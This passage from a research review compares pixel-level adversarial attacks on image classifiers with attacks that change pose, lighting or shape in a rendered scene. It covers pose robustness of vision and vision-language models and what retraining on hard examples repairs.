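Zeng and colleagues also tried to explain pixel attacks in physical terms. They first found a pixel change ΔY that fooled the network on an image Y. They then searched for a change Δθ to the scene whose render would match the attacked image, by minimising

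‖Y + ΔY − R(θ + Δθ)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences in colour. They tried two optimisers with three step sizes each.

On AlexNet, the difference hardly fell. The new render kept the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in the vast majority the prediction returned to the correct label. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a matching scene either doesn't exist or can't be found with current optimisation methods.

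The experiment can't separate these two explanations. If a search barely moves, its final render will look much like the original image, which AlexNet had classified correctly. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether a better optimiser could have matched the attack, especially if it could adjust the surface direction at every pixel. Repainting each visible point of the object separately could certainly match it, since, as Zeng and colleagues point out, this has the same effect as changing each pixel.

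They suggest using the mismatch as a defence by estimating the scene behind an image, rendering it again, and giving the new render to the network. This might remove a pixel attack, but it would not remove a hard example found by turning a bus, because an accurate reconstruction would show the bus at the same angle.

The same mismatch makes pixel attacks hard to learn from. A developer who sees that slightly altering a few thousand pixels turned "bus" into "boat" doesn't know what kind of photograph to collect. A failure caused by a small rotation and a dimmer lamp gives the developer an idea of what to test next, and undoing one change at a time shows which mattered. This advantage also depends on having few parameters, because a list of 400,000 altered surface angles is no more informative than a list of altered pixels.

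### Visible change and realism

Physical attacks are cruder by Zeng and colleagues' measure because they change the image more. Liu and colleagues view them more favourably because they judge changes by whether the result looks natural. Besides the pictures with a largest colour change of 0.82, they compared lighting, shape and pixel changes at 0.12 and 0.53, and judged the physical versions more realistic at several of these sizes.

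This comparison used example pictures, without ratings from viewers. The measure also favours the physical changes because it counts only the largest change to any pixel value. New lighting that reaches 0.82 on one bright edge scores the same as noise that changes every pixel by 0.82. A comparison at equal average change would be fairer.

Some attacks fall between pixel-space attacks and searches over an object model's parameters. *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (Luo, Mobahi and Bengio, 2020) starts with a pixel gradient and keeps only the part that has a natural structure. It has no object model, so the structure comes from assumptions about how images change.

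One version bends the image. It assumes that each small patch keeps its brightness as it moves, so a motion (ẋ, ẏ) changes the brightness Z of a pixel at the rate

Ż = −(Zₓẋ + Z_yẏ),

where Zₓ and Z_y measure how quickly brightness varies across and down the picture. The method finds the motion that raises the loss fastest, with a penalty on large movements and another on differences between neighbouring pixels. The result is a smooth warp. A second version changes colours while discouraging changes to edges. After one such recolouring, a classifier's confidence that a picture of a toy cow showed a cow fell from 87.29% to 61.16%.

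A smooth warp is easier to interpret than noise. In one example, the warp raised the back of a garbage truck, and the classifier changed its prediction to "minibus". But a smooth warp can still distort an object so much that its original label no longer fits. When Luo and colleagues applied the warp ten times to a rugby ball, it flattened the ball until the classifier predicted "ski", and they write that the ball was no longer recognisable by then. A parametric model with a fixed mesh rules this out, because turning or relighting the ball never changes its shape.

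### Who could cause the failure?

A pixel attacker needs access to the image after the camera takes it, or must print the altered picture and hold it in view. Someone attacking through the scene only needs to change what is in front of the camera. Scene failures can also happen without an attacker, such as when a bus stops at an angle the model handles poorly.

Researchers often require pixel changes to be too small to see, but invisibility matters for security only if a person will check the image. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out that a machine can't tell whether its input was changed a little or a lot, so both kinds of change have the same effect on security. They compare this with earlier research on spam filters, in which an attacker could rewrite every character of a message. Zeng and colleagues found that physical attacks are more visible, but by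 this argument that doesn't make them less dangerous where no one is watching. Liu and colleagues go further and say that limits on pixel changes have no security motivation.

A physical attack must still work once it is built. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a precise robot could set up their small rotations and shifts, but they didn't try it. Hull and colleagues note in their survey that a 3D printer needs a mesh with no holes, ordinary printers can't reproduce every colour, and covering a large object is expensive. Some attackers therefore use a sticker on only part of a vehicle, such as a door.

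Work on robots in 2026 suggests that painted objects can clear these obstacles. *Beyond the Patch* describes tests of a printed cube and a printed cylinder against a robot control network, with 30 trials per object across five starting arm positions and six object positions. The attack was slightly weaker than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and print quality, but it still misled the robot. *Tex3D* compares textures designed for a whole object with flat printed patches. The patches were more sensitive to viewpoint and exact placement, while the object textures remained effective when physically deployed. In both attacks, colours can vary freely across a surface, so the results show that a pixel-like pattern can work in the real world, but not how often an ordinary object in an ordinary position would cause a failure.

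For accidental failures, frequency matters more than the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right on only 2.80% of images under rotations and shifts found by an adversarial search, but on 60.93% under random ones. The second figure is closer to what a user would experience, although real photographs are rarely tilted by 30 degrees. These failures can happen without an attacker, since even random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by more than 30 percentage points compared with unaltered images.

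### Does robustness to one bring robustness to the other?

Liu and colleagues doubt that training against pixel attacks also protects a network from bad angles, as it would if both kinds of attack exposed the same weakness. They argue that such training produces networks that resist only unrealistic images. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it protects against rotations and shifts. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of training. In the last kind, the program tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and learned from the worst.

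| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| Against pixel attacks | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
| Against the worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

Training against pixel attacks made almost no difference to robustness against rotations and shifts, except on MNIST, where accuracy under the worst rotation and shift fell from 26.02% with standard training to 1.20%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, their effects were roughly additive, which is consistent with the two attacks exploiting separate weaknesses.

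Tramèr and Boneh (2019) ran the reverse test in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, training one CIFAR-10 network against pixel attacks and another against rotations and shifts. The first classified 71.0% of images correctly under pixel attack, but the paper's reported averages imply only about 9% under rotation and shift. The second classified about 83% correctly under rotation and shift and none under pixel attack. On MNIST, their standard network already had 0.0% accuracy under rotation and shift, so they could not have seen the drop that Engstrom and colleagues reported.

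Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the two kinds of robustness conflict in a simple artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and each image has one strong pixel and 10,000 weak ones. The strong pixel equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. Each weak pixel averages only 0.02 times the label, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single weak pixel barely predicts the label, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 also matches it 97.7% of the time.

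A pixel attack that changes every value by 0.04 towards the wrong label flips the sign of the weak pixels' average, so a classifier that uses this average is right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses the strong pixel is still right 97.3% of the time. Shifting the picture instead moves the strong pixel away from the position the classifier uses but leaves the average of the weak pixels almost unchanged. The classifier therefore has to resist each attack by relying on information that the other destroys.

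If the shift can move the strong pixel to any of N positions, their theorem states that the average error under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 1/2, so for large N no classifier can do much better than that.

The conflict between resisting pixel changes and resisting rotations and shifts is less extreme on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image, and it was right 65.7% of the time against an attacker who could choose between them. Without any conflict, it could have reached 71.0% at best. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller pixel change. The compute needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks it covers,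 which is a drawback for an object model that varies pose, lighting, shape and material.

These experiments rotated flat pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about rendered objects. They suggest that training against pixel attacks won't fix failures caused by pose. It might help more with altered surface directions, which change the image in a similarly local way, but neither study tested this. *Tex3D* provides some recent evidence on painted objects, as its textures remained effective against several common defences.

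### The cost in clean accuracy

In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, protection against pixel attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12.4 percentage points, while training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts lowered it by only 1.3. On ImageNet, training on the worst of ten left accuracy almost the same, at 76.14% compared with 75.96% without it. But training on random rotations and shifts cut ImageNet accuracy to 65.96%.

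Luo and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary pixel attacks wastes part of a network's capacity on changes that may never occur in natural images. The artificial task suggests that robustness can also reduce accuracy by making a classifier give up useful information. A classifier that used both the strong pixel and the weak ones would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 97.7% for either alone. But in that task the classifier loses the same accuracy whichever attack it resists, so the task doesn't explain why pixel robustness reduced accuracy so much more on CIFAR-10.

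Structured changes did little harm to accuracy when Luo and colleagues combined them with the right standard augmentation. Their best results on three datasets beat the best existing method by 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points. These gains are small and come from the best of several combinations. Another combination lowered accuracy by more than four points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so it is unknown whether the training made the networks more robust.

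Liu and colleagues report that adding adversarially lit renders to the training data did not noticeably reduce their classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was about 77% with or without them. However, they added only 100 renders to a dataset of photographs, which is too few to show how training on more would affect accuracy.

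## Which failures turn up, and do current models still have them?

Turning a familiar object to an unfamiliar angle causes some of the best-documented failures. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) measured how many poses of everyday objects a classifier could recognise. Later studies tested newer networks, people, and models that also handle text.

### Any angle, any position

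Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, after checking the classifier's answers and comparing renders with real photographs. The set contained 20 vehicles and ten street objects, such as a traffic light. The classifier was right on 83.23% of renders that showed the objects upright, from 12 directions and three distances, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet itself. All the renders had a plain background, so the classifier could use only the object to choose a label.

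Each render used three random angles, each drawn from a full turn, and three random coordinates that kept the object's centre in the frame. The renders covered bright, medium and dark white light. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the renders correctly, which is the source of the often-quoted 97% failure rate.

This rate covers a much wider range of views than a driver would normally see, including upside-down buses, objects so close that the frame cuts them off, and objects far from the camera. Most correct answers came from closer objects. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how many renders people could recognise, and they call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task, so some of the 97% may be unfair tests. But people could easily recognise many of the failures, and the network also misclassified real photographs of objects in unusual poses.

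The network was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median confidence of 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones. A system that ignored uncertain answers would therefore avoid many of the errors, but not all, because mistakes with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the range of every pose parameter.

Lighting may have mattered a good deal in the few poses that the network could handle. An object's accuracy typically varied by 2.29 percentage points between the three lighting settings, which is large relative to the typical accuracy of 3.09%. Alcorn and colleagues conclude from the same variation that lighting made little difference.

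In another test, they started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians.

| Parameter | New values that caused a failure | Smallest change that caused a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
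| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

The closest of 100 random angles is usually within about 2° of the starting angle. The network therefore seems to have handled small rotations in most cases, but not a tilt that a steep kerb might cause. ImageNet's photographers favoured ordinary views, so a lack of training images from unusual angles could explain much of this. But Madan and colleagues later found such failures within the range of views their networks had trained on, so it can't be the only cause.

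### How the search and the transfer test worked

Random sampling was enough to find errors, but Alcorn and colleagues also tried to produce specific ones, targeting each object's 50 most frequent wrong labels. Random search reached the typical target in 78% of attempts, and gradient descent with finite differences did so in 92%. Both methods had 100 steps, but the finite-difference method needed 18 renders per step for its nine parameters (it described each angle by its sine and cosine), while random search appears to have used one. The extra renders may explain some of the finite-difference method's advantage. Gradients from a differentiable renderer, which were approximate and surprisingly noisy, reached only 32%, though the paper warns that this figure is not directly comparable.

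Inception-v3's failures mostly transferred to other models. The test used 1,350 renders of each object, all of which Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% wrong on the 13 objects it could also recognize.

These figures are only limited evidence that the networks share weaknesses. The same paper reports that AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so one would expect a rate of 99.9% even if the two networks' failures were unrelated. Matching mistakes are better evidence. Out of 1,000 possible labels, AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors.

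Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven objects from the same classes that were not used in training, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what the training objects look like from every side, but little about how other objects in their classes look when turned.

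### Viewpoints and larger training sets

*ViewFool* provided ImageNet-V, a benchmark of difficult viewpoints. Hull and colleagues report that *ViewFool* found the transformer ViT-B/16 more robust to pose attacks than the convolutional network ResNet-50. Madan and colleagues found the opposite, but the transformers they tested were also less accurate.

A larger successor, ImageNet-V+, has 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* uses it to test 40 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers. The best, a large transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 29.37%. Earlier remedies for pixel attacks and image corruption did not help much.

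CLIP-type networks learn from images and captions collected from the web. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested several of these networks without further training. In the table, ViT-B/32 is a small version and ViT-L/14 is a large one. The photographs come from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 77.5% | 44.5% | 27.5% |
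| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 81.1% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 80.7% | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 86.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 86.8% | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.5% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 88.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% |

Larger networks did better at difficult viewpoints in every family. But the four large networks are more than 20 points apart on ImageNet-V+, despite being within two points of each other on photographs, so size doesn't explain everything. The newer ones had better training methods or more data. Training on web data wasn't enough by itself, since the smallest OpenAI model did slightly worse than the best ImageNet network.

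These scores measure how well failures transfer between networks, not how many failures each network has. The search that produced ImageNet-V+ targeted ViT-B/16, so it selected viewpoints that are hard for that network. A new search targeting MetaCLIP might find quite different viewpoints.

The improvement is less clear on real photographs. On a set showing objects in unusual poses, OpenAI's smallest CLIP scored 47.2% and its largest 47.9%. MetaCLIP rose from 48.9% to 58.9%. But most of these models scored only slightly higher on another test from the same collection, so pose may not have been their main difficulty with these photographs.

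Systems that use CLIP to process images also have this weakness. LLaVA, an open vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in words), encodes each image with OpenAI's large CLIP. Ruan and colleagues asked it to describe the synthetic objects and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly. The version with 13 billion parameters succeeded on 48.7% of ordinary multi-view renders but 21.2% of ImageNet-V+. The version with 7 billion scored 46.7% and 20.4%. The larger model did only slightly better, presumably because both versions get their image information from the same encoder.

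They also replaced that encoder with two versions trained against pixel attacks. The larger LLaVA's score on ImageNet-V+ fell from 21.2% to 12.1% with one and 8.4% with the other. This is evidence that protection against pixel changes doesn't protect against difficult views of an object, and it is more direct than the evidence from flat rotations.

Newer encoders aren't always better. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests how well image features identify objects as the viewpoint moves away from the reference views. CLIP and the DINO family held up best, while the more recent SigLIP2 and TIPS lost much of their accuracy at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the strongest but was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at those viewpoints.

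### People need time too

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and vision models the same test. They rendered 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes without a background, each in 180 random rotations. To help select the test images, they used EfficientNet, a strong classifier trained on 300 million images. They kept an upright view of each object, a rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, for 45 of the objects, a rotated view that it misclassified.

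Each viewer chose between the right name and a plausible wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150. Flickering noise followed each image to interrupt further processing. Everyone then repeated the test without a time limit and took two seconds per image on average.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
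| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The selection put the networks at a disadvantage, because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified nearly half the rotated images and the wrong name came from its predictions. But even on the rotated images that EfficientNet classified correctly, the five networks averaged only 80.0%, while people without a time limit were almost perfect. Unfamiliar computer graphics can't explain the gap either, since all five networks did well on renders turned by only 10°.

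The effect of viewing time suggests that people do extra processing to recognize objects in unusual poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites an older finding that the time people need to recognize an object grows linearly with its angle from upright. An ordinary vision network takes the same time to process every image. One possible explanation is that later stages of human vision feed information back to earlier ones, and the noise interrupts this feedback. Another is that evidence takes time to accumulate.

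People who saw each image for 40 milliseconds scored about as well as the networks but failed on different images. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its legs, although most people recognised its overall shape. People had more trouble than the networks with jellyfish. They may have seen only a shape that would also fit a lampshade, while the networks could use the fine surface patterns.

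Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models do better because they can reconsider the image after reading the two names. That can't be the whole reason, because the Claude models had the same opportunity and did no better than the vision networks. But at least one family of models, Gemini, had nearly closed the gap on this test by 2024. The test was limited to two choices and 96 rotated images, and unlike Ruan and colleagues' AdvDreamer, it didn't search for the poses that were hardest for each model.

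Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 failed on 97% of random poses. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, according to figures that Ollikka and colleagues cite. The difference between these rates isn't a direct measure of progress, because the objects were different and Alcorn and colleagues also varied position and distance.

### One condition at a time

Conditions other than pose can also make a scene difficult. In *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024) generated 1,372 short videos in simulated indoor scenes. Each video varies one condition around a target object and holds the rest constant. They tested three detectors and three segmentation models, which outline objects. All six were open-vocabulary models, which look for objects described in words rather than objects on a fixed list.

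Accuracy fell as articulated parts, such as doors and drawers, opened. Ge and colleagues suggest that existing datasets mostly show washing machines and microwaves with their doors closed. Accuracy rose with brightness until about the middle of the range, then levelled off. Accuracy dropped steeply once less than half of the target was visible.

Models did best at medium zoom. Very close views cut out the surroundings that help to identify an object, while distant ones made the object too small. In a separate test with many objects per scene, the best detector, Grounding DINO, had an average precision of 66.3 out of 100 for large objects but 11.9 for small ones. Camera pitch had a less regular effect, but models generally did better when the camera looked down, possibly because people often photograph household objects from above.

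Developers can use these curves to decide what data to collect. If accuracy collapses when less than half of a chair is visible, more photographs of fully visible chairs won't help much. Ge and colleagues report that a smaller set of real recordings showed the same trends. But changing one condition at a time can't reveal failures that occur only when several conditions change together.

### Spatial reasoning is a different problem

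A model can recognise every object in a scene and still get their arrangement wrong. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests this by having vision-language models combine several views of a scene. It controls the scene, including its number of degrees of freedom, but doesn't search for the scenes on which a model does worst. In the 3D setting with three degrees of freedom, accuracy in July 2026 ranged from 2.0% for GPT-4o to 63.3% for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

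GPT-4o chose the right name for 84.8% of the rotated objects in the test by Ollikka and colleagues. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one test offered two choices, but they suggest that naming a rotated object and working out a layout are separate abilities. In one example from *MultiView-Bench*, a model gets two steps of 2D reasoning right, then fails the third, which requires reasoning about the 3D scene.

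Newer models are clearly better at combining views, though they still fail often. Restricting a scene to fewer degrees of freedom helped weaker models, but for the newest ones, the scenes didn't follow a simple order from easy to hard. Replacing the synthetic shapes with realistic objects raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

### Failures that shrink with newer models

Researchers can also look for failures by changing the question instead of the picture. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 ordinary photographs to train one model to write questions that another would get wrong. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards. The questioner earned a reward only if a third model judged the question valid and the answer wrong, and the reward was larger for questions unlike earlier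 ones.

Training the questioner raised the share of valid questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered wrongly from 32.20% to 47.58%. Without the two rewards for variety, the share reached 66.70%, but the questioner kept reusing a few kinds of question.

The researchers then compared models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model failed on questions requiring particular skills.

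| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Reading text | 55.0% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Identifying materials | 55.7% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Comparing parts | 55.7% | 30.4% | 22.2% |
| Judging what is next to what | 51.4% | 46.3% | 16.4% |
| Completing an image | 42.9% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
| Spotting fine differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

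The 8-billion-parameter model failed far less often on the last four skills, including one that is clearly spatial. Jain, Yang and colleagues attribute this to scale, but the model also belongs to a newer generation. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters within one generation improved adjacency and fine differences much less than moving to the newer model did, and it made image completion worse. Only part comparison improved mostly with size. Better training or data may therefore explain more of the improvement than scale does.

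The newest model's overall failure rate also rose from 29.37% to 38.97% when the questioner grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some failures that seem to disappear in a better model may therefore only have become harder to find. These rates are approximate because an automatic judge marked the answers, and its marks matched human judgments 75% of the time.

Someone with an object model can treat these results as possible failures to test, for example by rendering a misread sign at other angles and in other light.

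## How are hard examples used in training, and what do they repair?

A search for failures produces correctly labeled images that the network gets wrong, and developers can then train the network on them. Training schedules differ mainly in how often developers repeat the search as the network changes.

The simplest schedule adds one batch of hard examples:

```
train the network on the data D
search for hard examples H against that network
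retrain the network on D and H together
```

Retraining changes the weights, so some of the network's new failures may not resemble those in H. Counterexample-guided augmentation therefore repeats the search:

```
train the network on D
repeat until failures are rare or time runs out:
    search for hard examples H against the current network
    add H to D
    retrain the network on D
```

Adversarial training, which tries to solve the min–max problem, searches throughout training:

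```
repeat for each batch of training scenes:
    search each scene's allowed set for the highest loss
    adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the scenes found
```

This keeps the hard examples up to date, but it takes a lot of computation. Training on 10,000 batches of 32 scenes would need 3.2 million renders, even with only ten renders per search.

### Adding one batch

Jain and colleagues took VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and trained the last layer of each on 12,843 renders of twelve kinds of object. To make the networks more robust, they then replaced a random half of these renders with hard examples made from the same scenes and trained for another 20 passes through the data.

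They did this separately for each of their three attacks. The table shows each network's accuracy on images from the same attack as its hard examples.

| Network and attack | Before retraining | After retraining, old hard examples | After retraining, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, iterative fast gradient sign | 52.9% | 93.6% | 79.7% |
| VGG-16, gradient descent | 65.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
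| VGG-16, Carlini-Wagner | 48.5% | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-50, iterative fast gradient sign | 46.8% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-50, gradient descent | 61.2% | 94.7% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner | 69.7% | 95.5% | 71.1% |

Only the rerun tests robustness, because it searched for new failures of the retrained network, while the old hard examples came from attacks on the original one. Suppose a classifier recognises a bus turned by up to 20 degrees, and a search in steps of 5 degrees finds its first failure at 25. Retraining extends the classifier's range to 27 degrees. It now gets the old hard example right, so testing on that example alone would suggest a complete repair, but a new search finds a failure at 30 degrees.

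The old examples are still a useful test because they show objects that were not in the training set. VGG-16's score of 95.0% on them means that it learned to handle these poses in general rather than just memorising the training images.

VGG-16 became more robust after training on Carlini-Wagner examples. Its accuracy was 87.9% when the attack was rerun, while its accuracy on unaltered renders fell from 98.6% to 98.0%. It also resisted the other two attacks, with accuracies of 88.4% under iterative fast gradient sign and 91.8% under gradient descent. The rerun used only 232 test images, so the margin of error on the 87.9% is about four percentage points. Each attack took only five steps, and a longer search might find more failures.

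After retraining, ResNet-50 scored about 95% on the old hard examples, but its accuracy in the reruns was within five points of where it started. Training on iterative fast gradient sign examples even lowered its accuracy under the gradient descent attack from 61.2% to 33.1%. These results need checking, because part of the paper's ResNet-50 table repeats the figures for VGG-16. If the remaining figures are correct, retraining taught ResNet-50 to recognise the old failures but barely improved its robustness.

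Jain and colleagues appear to have retrained only the last layer, which may have limited the repair. The earlier layers extract features from the image, and if they stayed the same, retraining could only change how the network combined those features.

Retraining had a larger downside for the street-scene detector SqueezeDet. Jain and colleagues replaced a quarter of its training images with hard examples and trained the whole network for 6,000 more steps. Its mean average precision rose from 65.9 to 72.8 on hard examples but fell from 99.4 to 84.7 on unaltered scenes. One possible cause is that the attack moved and turned the cars but the training data kept their original bounding boxes, which may have taught the detector to place boxes less precisely.

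### Repeating the search

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues tested the repeated schedule on SqueezeDet. Their image generator pastes pictures of one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, onto one of 35 road backgrounds, and scales each car to suit its distance. Fourteen numbers set the background, the cars and their positions, and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour.

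The detector was first trained on 1,500 random images. More images were then drawn at random, and the ones it failed on were kept. An image counted as a failure if precision (the share of predicted boxes that matched a car) or recall (the share of cars found) was below 75%. In each round, half of the failures were available for training and the other half became a test set.

The table gives the precision of the best detector from each round.

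| Detector | Random images | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | | |
| Retrained once | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | |
| Retrained twice | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| Retrained three times | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

The last figure in each of the first three rows is low because the search had just selected those images for fooling that detector, not because the detector had become worse. Accuracy on random images rose slightly, so the repairs did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary scenes from the generator.

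Search time is better evidence of progress. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. The images were drawn at random, so failures take longer to find when they are rarer. If every search aimed for the same number of failures and ran at the same speed, failures were less than an eighth as common after three rounds of retraining.

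The detector also lost some of its earlier improvement. Its precision on failures from the first search fell from 86.5% to 83.8% in the final round, although those failures were still in the training data. Another detector from that round scored only 72.7% on them, barely better than the original detector. Part of the reason may be that the first batch of failures was diluted, from about 15% of the training set after one round to about 9% of the best detector's training set after three.

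No mixing ratio was consistently best. Dreossi and colleagues tried adding failures equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the original training set. The best detector used 17% in the first round, 50% in the second and 17% in the third. They chose each round's best detector using the same test sets that appear in the table, so the table's scores are probably a little too high.

### Choosing which failures to add

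A batch of hard examples can contain the same mistake many times. If 700 of 750 failures show a white car in the same forest, the detector learns little about other roads. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) automates counterexample-guided augmentation and offers both passive and active samplers. Passive samplers produce varied failures, while active samplers use earlier results to find similar failures quickly.

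Dreossi and colleagues compared four samplers by adding 750 failures from each to the training data. An active sampler, based on the cross-entropy method, raised precision by an average of 16.1 percentage points but recall by only 6.2. The other three, which sampled more widely, raised precision by 14.4 to 16.1 points and recall by 14.3 to 14.6. Training on a narrow set of failures seems to have reduced false detections but helped the detector find fewer of the cars it had missed than training on a wider set did.

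An error table also recorded the scene parameters of every failure, along with features such as car colour. In one set of 500 failures, the most frequent combination was a forest road with a white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera. It occurred only 13 times, so no single pattern explained most of the errors. The table still helped guide the search. When the generator concentrated on cars and backgrounds that often caused errors, 10,000 attempts produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for random images. Adding 250 of these guided failures to the training set worked almost as well as adding 750 random ones, with precision of 74.9% against 76.3% on the same test set and nearly identical recall.

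Jain and colleagues tried to measure the value of a batch before training on it. Their score, called information worth, groups images by the label the network predicts and measures how mixed the true labels are in each group:

Ê = Σᵢ γᵢ Eᵢ.

Eᵢ is the entropy of the true labels among images that the network assigns to class i, and γᵢ is the share of images in that group. The entropy is zero if every image that the network labels as a bus is one, and high if half of them are boats. Images that look less like their starting scene count for less, because Jain and colleagues treat them as less realistic.

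Of the three attacks on VGG-16, Carlini-Wagner produced the examples with the highest information worth (0.96), followed by iterative fast gradient sign (0.89) and gradient descent (0.72). Training on the Carlini-Wagner examples also gave the highest average accuracy over the three rerun attacks, at 89.4%. Gradient descent examples gave 84.8% and iterative fast gradient sign examples 82.9%, the reverse of their order by information worth, but the gap is small for 232 images. Information worth also ignores repetition, since copying every image in a batch ten times leaves all the shares and entropies unchanged.

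### When retraining doesn't help

Madan and colleagues found no benefit from adding hard examples in their artificial problem with 100 coordinates. The attack rate was still 1.0 after they added 20,000 failures to 100,000 random training points.

Their explanation is that adding the failures only makes the training set slightly larger, because the failures come from the same distribution. The network needed far more data. With 20 coordinates, 100,000 training points could be enough, but 100 coordinates required almost a hundred times as many. That suggests the network needed around ten million points, compared with the 120,000 they used.

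This explanation is incomplete because the failures lie near the true boundary between classes, where the network lacks data, so 20,000 of them should help more than 20,000 random points. They may still be too few, since the network's boundary in 100 dimensions can be wrong in many places. Each added failure corrects the boundary nearby, and the next search can find failures elsewhere.

Retraining could also have partly helped even though the attack rate was 1.0, because the search ran for up to 1,500 rounds per point and could find failures even if they had become much rarer or further away. Madan and colleagues don't report how far away the failures were after retraining. Dreossi and colleagues instead measured how long random sampling took to find failures. Both results could be true of the same network, because it might fail on far fewer random scenes while still having a failure close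 to every success.

The training data may also explain why retraining helped in the other experiments. VGG-16 was almost perfect on the original renders but lost about 16 points when Jain and colleagues chose the worst of five small random rotations, so its training images probably included few such angles, which the hard examples then supplied. Dreossi and colleagues did draw their failures from the same generator as the training data, as in the artificial problem, but they had only 14 scene parameters and 1,500 training images. Adding 750 failures increased that training set by half.

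Madan and colleagues conclude that adding adversarial examples to the training set is not enough to prevent failures within the training distribution. However, they ran the retraining experiment only on abstract points, not on their rendered objects. They also tested only a single batch, which leaves open whether repeated searches would have helped. Still, the experiment shows that hard examples don't automatically make a network robust, even when they are numerous and all correctly labeled.

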